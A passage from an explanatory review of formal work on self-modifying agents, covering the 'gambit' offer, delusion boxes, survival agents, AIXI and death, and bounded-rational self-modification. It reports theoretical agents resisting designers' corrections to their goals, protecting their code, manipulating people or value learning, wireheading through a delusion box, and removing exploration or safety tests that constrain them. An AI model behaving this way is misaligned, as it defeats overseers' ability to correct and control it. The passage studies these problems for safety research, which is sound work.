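The theorem and the gambit are therefore consistent. Theorem 16 is close to what Orseau and Ring had argued about agents whose code the environment cannot read.

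How much this matters depends on how often modification independence holds. Everitt and colleagues call it "mainly a technical assumption" for beliefs, and find it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. That seems fair for a program running where nobody can inspect it. The assumption is much stronger if owners, customers or rivals can read the code and treat the agent accordingly. In Omohundro's deterrent example, the agent adopts a taste for revenge because its opponent can see it and will behave differently. The agent that wants its stored utility function to read zero violates the assumption for utility, since its utility depends directly on its own code. The survival agent violates it in the same way, but in its case the dependence leads it to refuse.

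*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) comes close to the same point. It restates the 2016 result with three conditions, the last of which is that "the reward function itself must not endorse self-modifications". This condition excludes the gambit if "reward function" includes whatever process gives out the reward. It doesn't if the term means only the agent's own utility function, because a reward-seeker's utility function doesn't refer to code.

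*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers agents that live among other agents. A rational agent should change its utility function only if it expects to do better by its current one. The paper's main example is a change that leads others to treat the agent better, which requires that they can at least partly observe the change. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, describes a similar case in which criminal systems add law-abiding terms to their utility functions to stay out of prison. These agents give up less than a simpleton does, but they too sacrifice part of their goals to get something they value under those goals.

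Accurate foresight still matters when the offer may be false. Suppose that action 0 earns only 0.1 a step if the offer is false. A realistic agent knows it would be stuck taking action 0, so it values a false offer at 0.9 and accepts only if the offer has more than about a 56% chance of being genuine. An ignorant agent assumes it could notice the mistake after one step and go back to earning 0.6 a step, so it values a false offer at 4.9 and accepts if the chance is more than about 12%.

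### What refusing costs

A realistic agent protects its original utility function whether or not that function is good. Everitt and colleagues list three problems with this. The most obvious is that designers who specified the wrong goals may want to correct them, and the agent will resist. To the agent, the correction looks like Heinisch's offer. If the corrected agent's future is worth 0.1 a step by the mistaken function, the agent again compares 0.9 with 5.4. Those numbers stay the same even though the new goals are the ones its designers wanted all along.

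*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) tries to avoid this problem by splitting the reward function in two. A fixed "container" function looks up the current version of a "payload" function, which people can update. The agent protects the container but has no drive to protect the payload. With this split alone, the agent could gain by manipulating people into uploading a payload function that returns huge rewards. That would be an improvement by the container's standards, much as a function that is always satisfied is an improvement by Agent 2's standards. The design therefore adds a safety layer.

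Learning values raises a similar difficulty. Some designs start an agent with a rough utility function and replace it as the agent learns more about what people want. A realistic agent judges those future replacements by the rough function it has now, so it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it learns. Those values can make it unwilling to learn new ones, or lead it to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong finds that the manipulation problem "can be fully solved" for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warns that this may be too restrictive.

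The third problem is exploration. An agent that always takes the action it currently thinks best may never find out that its picture of the world is wrong, so designers sometimes make it act at random occasionally. Suppose it does this on one step in twenty, and expects 0.1 from a random action and 0.6 from its preferred one. Exploring lowers its expected average from 0.6 to 0.575. A realistic agent that can rewrite itself may remove the exploration to recover that 0.025, based on the same estimates the exploration was meant to test.

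## What changes if the environment can rewrite the agent, or the agent makes mistakes?

In the original gambit, the environment can read the agent's code, but only the agent can change it. The agent also makes no mistakes, meaning that it always takes the action it estimates to be best. In their companion paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the code as well. They also gave the agent a delusion box, an imagined device that lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them.

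The box runs a small program that the agent supplies with each action. At first the program passes every observation on unchanged, but a reward-seeker can replace it with one that always reports a reward of 1. Ring and Orseau calculate that the agent will do this at the latest when its probability of having a box exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is its average reward without using the box. This is the same as the gambit's cautious threshold, but the agent gives up much less by using the box than by accepting the gambit, because it can still reason, receive information alongside the false reward, and change its mind at the next step.

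A reliable box also removes the agent's incentive to accept the gambit. In the earlier example, an offer with an 80% chance of being genuine was worth 84 over 100 steps, compared with 70 for refusing. With the box, refusing is worth 100, and no offer can be worth more.

### When the reward-seeker guards its code

If the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the agent only proposes its next program. The environment decides which program will actually run and includes it in the observation. The agent's value formula therefore averages over both the programs the environment might install and what the agent might see. Such an environment can turn the agent into a simpleton without offering it a reward, and can also reverse the change.

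Ring and Orseau consider a special case with only two possible programs, the original reward-seeker and a simpleton. The simpleton always sets the box to output 0, so its reward is 0 at every step, while the original agent sets the box to output 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. The reward-seeker and the survival agent also have the same horizon function, so the optimal reward-seeker, which knows the true environment, behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent (Statement 6). For agents that have to learn, Ring and Orseau expect similar behaviour in the limit but don't prove it.

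So the reward-seeker gives up its code in the gambit but protects it in the special case, because the rewards differ. Over 100 steps of the gambit, it gets 70 for keeping its code and 100 for giving it up. In the special case, it gets 100 for keeping it and 0 for losing it. Its code has only instrumental value, as a means to reward. The survival agent's goal is to keep its code, so it scores 100 for keeping it and 0 for losing it in both settings.

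Ring and Orseau think that the result has a more general meaning, and that real reward-seekers with a delusion box could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". That seems right as long as the agent gets no reward for becoming simple. But suppose the simpleton left the box alone and received a reward of 1 per step, while the environment would delete the original program after 60 steps. Keeping the original program would then be worth 60 and becoming simple 100, so the reward-seeker would again accept the gambit.

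The survival agent would not accept reward for becoming simple, but it can be made to behave simply in other ways. Statement 5 describes an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes action 0, then restores it. A learning survival agent eventually stops trying action 0, so it would never find out if the environment later stopped punishing that action. With only two actions, it would take action 1 forever and look much like a simpleton.

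### The other three agents

The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box, because it can't learn anything new about the world from a program it wrote itself. According to Statement 7, it does not reduce to a survival agent either. Ring and Orseau argue this with a simpler, related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. They assume that a modified agent sees only a predictable 0, so the agent must keep its code to be surprised, but it must also explore to find something surprising.

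That argument depends on the environment showing a predictable 0. In the gambit, the environment shows the simpleton a complex stream instead, so the knowledge-seeker no longer needs its code to receive information.

The prediction-seeker comes closer to a survival agent. In its special case, the simpleton switches the box off, so all its observations come from a complex world and the utility function records many wrong predictions. The original agent can use the box to feed itself predictable observations forever, and the optimal version protects its code so that it can keep doing so. A learning agent has a harder time because it needs information about its surroundings to avoid being rewritten, and getting that information requires it to observe the world and make prediction errors. Ring and Orseau still expect it to find the box "quite appealing".

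The goal-seeker faces a similar conflict, and Ring and Orseau leave open what it would do because that depends heavily on the goal. It might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might ignore the box and pursue the goal in the world, or, if that is dangerous, go straight to the box.

An environment that can rewrite the agent could also tamper with the agent's evidence for an offer. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study environments that can change an agent's memory of its past. The learner in the gambit trusts the offer because it remembers many kept promises. An environment that can write those memories could gain the learner's trust without keeping any promises.

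### Is a simpleton dead?

Orseau and Ring call an agent mortal if it can lose the ability to optimise. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death more strictly, as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. They find that AIXI's mathematics can already represent this. AIXI considers some environments that may stop producing observations, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. If it gives one observation a probability of 0.5, another 0.3 and all others 0, then 0.2 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

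They prove that this kind of death has the same value to the agent as a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. The 0 arises because the agent adds up future rewards and there are none after death, not because a designer chose it.

Because of this, adding a constant to every reward can change whether the agent seeks or avoids death. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.7 a step for 100 steps. Living is worth 70 and death 0, so it avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −30 while death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk.

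The same shift doesn't change the agent's choice in the gambit, because the simpleton still receives rewards and they shift too. The value of refusing falls from 70 to −30 and the value of a genuine offer falls from 100 to 0, so the gap is still 30. If the offer has an 80% chance of being genuine, the value of accepting is 84 before the shift, against 70 for refusing, and −16 after it, against −30. The agent accepts in both cases. The simpleton is therefore alive by Martin and colleagues' definition.

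The result would be different if accepting a false offer killed the agent. On the original scale, accepting would be worth $100p$, where $p$ is the chance that the offer is genuine, so the agent would accept only if $p$ were above 0.7. After subtracting 1 from each reward, a genuine offer and death are both worth 0 and refusing is worth −30, so the agent would accept even an offer it knew to be false.

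Martin and colleagues also find that AIXI becomes too confident of its safety, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to two environments, one safe and one with a 10% chance of death at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it assigns the safe one a probability of about 89%, even if it is actually in the dangerous one. For the same reason, a learner that had survived many risky operations would trust the next one too much. It would have no such evidence about an action it had never tried, and the same is true of the gambit's offer.

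Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the missing probability may reflect ignorance rather than death, because some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time has a one in two chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. If the rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3. If the risky action instead turned the agent into a simpleton that received 2 at every step, it would have a value of 2, because the rewards would continue.

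### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues proved that realistic agents keep acting well by their original goals, but the proof assumes that the agents always choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines four agents, each with a different flaw. The first sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one. The other three choose perfectly, but one has a slightly wrong utility function, one has slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, and one discounts the future too heavily. The paper keeps the assumption of modification independence, so the environment doesn't reward any of these agents for modifying themselves.

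Only the first agent's losses can grow over time. An agent with imperfect knowledge still picks the best successor by its own standards, so it has no reason to install one with worse knowledge. With a discount factor of 0.9, if its utilities are wrong by at most 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10 from any step onwards. If its beliefs are wrong by at most 0.01 instead, it loses at most about 1.65.

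For the agent that chooses imperfectly, Tětek and colleagues assume only that its whole future, as valued at the first step, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A loss that begins at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}$ of its size at the first step, so a late loss can be very large without breaking the limit. The expected loss from step $t$ onwards can be as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

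The second term is the most that any agent could lose. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound grows as follows:

| Step | Largest possible loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10, which is everything |

The proof includes an agent that comes close to the bound. Its action 1 gives a utility of 1 and its action 0 gives nothing. The agent installs a new policy at every step, takes action 1 for the first 66 steps, and then takes action 0 forever, so it ends up behaving like a simpleton without being offered a reward for it. From step 67 it loses all of the remaining discounted utility, which is worth 10 at that point but only $10\times0.9^{66}$, or slightly less than 0.01, when valued at the first step.

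Such an agent could also accept a bad offer if it came late enough. A change that made the agent lose 0.5 a step, or 5 in total, would be far outside the limit at the first step, but at step 60 the loss counts for just under 0.01, which is within the limit.

A worst-case bound does not show how likely these losses are. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do so badly, and they leave a full probabilistic analysis to later work. Their example agent loses future reward on a schedule that exactly matches the bound, whereas an agent that made small random errors might never come near it. They also assume that the agent can install any policy at any time and that no human can correct it. The loss matters only to someone who values step 67 more than the agent did at step 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound would not reach its maximum until step 918.

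The comparison to agents that cannot modify themselves has a further problem. Tětek and colleagues describe these agents as losing only $\varepsilon$, but a single fixed policy could follow the same schedule, with 66 good steps and then action 0 forever. This is ruled out only if the fixed agent must stay within $\varepsilon$ in every situation and not just at the start. Part of the difference therefore comes from holding the two kinds of agent to different standards.

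Their more reassuring result about imperfect knowledge doesn't cover the gambit, because modification independence fails there. Still, a small error lowers the agent's average reward only slightly. In the first reward-seeker example, the threshold for accepting was 62.5%. If the true chance is 62% and the agent believes it is 63%, it wrongly accepts and gets 69.6 on average instead of 70.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, describes Everitt and colleagues' results as conditional results for idealised agents. It separately mentions Tětek and colleagues for examining bounded rationality. If an agent revises the mechanism that chooses its successors, any guarantee for the old mechanism needs checking again.

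### Agents that are part of their environment

All these models keep some boundary between the agent and the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes it by having the environment compute the agent, so that no separate executor runs the agent's code. In one example, a survival agent made of cells in a grid tries to preserve a certain pattern, its "heart". The boundary between such an agent and its surroundings may soon blur, which makes it hard to say what would count as the agent dying or becoming a simpleton.

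They also observe that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent does well in every environment. For any such agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. This resembles the gambit in reverse, since it penalizes one program instead of rewarding one. If the reward depends only on the agent's current code, the agent could escape the penalty by becoming almost any other program, including a simpleton.

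Later work on AIXI takes the less drastic step of letting the agent predict itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes Self-AIXI, a variant that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on a prediction of its own behaviour after that. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows how to give Self-AIXI suitable beliefs using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

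*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that form beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and predict their own actions together with their observations. Such an agent could represent the central fact of the gambit, that after accepting it will only ever take action 0. It can also treat its own choice as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives the offer a 60% chance of being genuine, but 65% on the assumption that it accepts. If the threshold for accepting is 62.5%, it accepts, while an agent that ignored this evidence would refuse.

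Meulemans and colleagues developed the theory to explain cooperation between similar agents, and they do not apply it to offers of this kind. Wyeth and Hutter call it an open question how reflective AIXI, another variant that uses such an oracle, would view recursive self-improvement. Reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it would gain from better code.

### Changes that destroy the ability to learn

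An agent can also damage itself by becoming too complicated. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. In their example, the learner classifies points on a line by fitting a curve, and it may keep adding terms to the curve. Each added term improves the fit to its existing data or leaves it no worse. But if the curve can fit any labels, a good fit is no reason to trust its predictions for new points. Wang and colleagues prove that a general guarantee of learning survives if and only if there is a fixed limit on how flexible the learner can become. Their proof that an agent will pass every limit assumes that its utility function includes a bonus for flexibility.

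A simpleton would satisfy this condition easily, because it always gives the same answer and so has no flexibility. The guarantee only promises results close to the best that the learner's current set of possible answers allows. With one possible answer, the simpleton meets that standard without seeing any data. A separate result is the closest to the gambit. It shows that switching to a fixed, finite memory can make a learnable task unlearnable, but not that an agent would choose to switch.

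Wang and colleagues propose a second test, which would usually stop a learner from becoming simple. It allows a change only if the change reduces the learner's errors on separate data by a set margin. In the gambit, this test would block a change that the reward-seeker wants, so the reward-seeker would have a reason to remove the test first. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and say that something must also protect the test from the agent.
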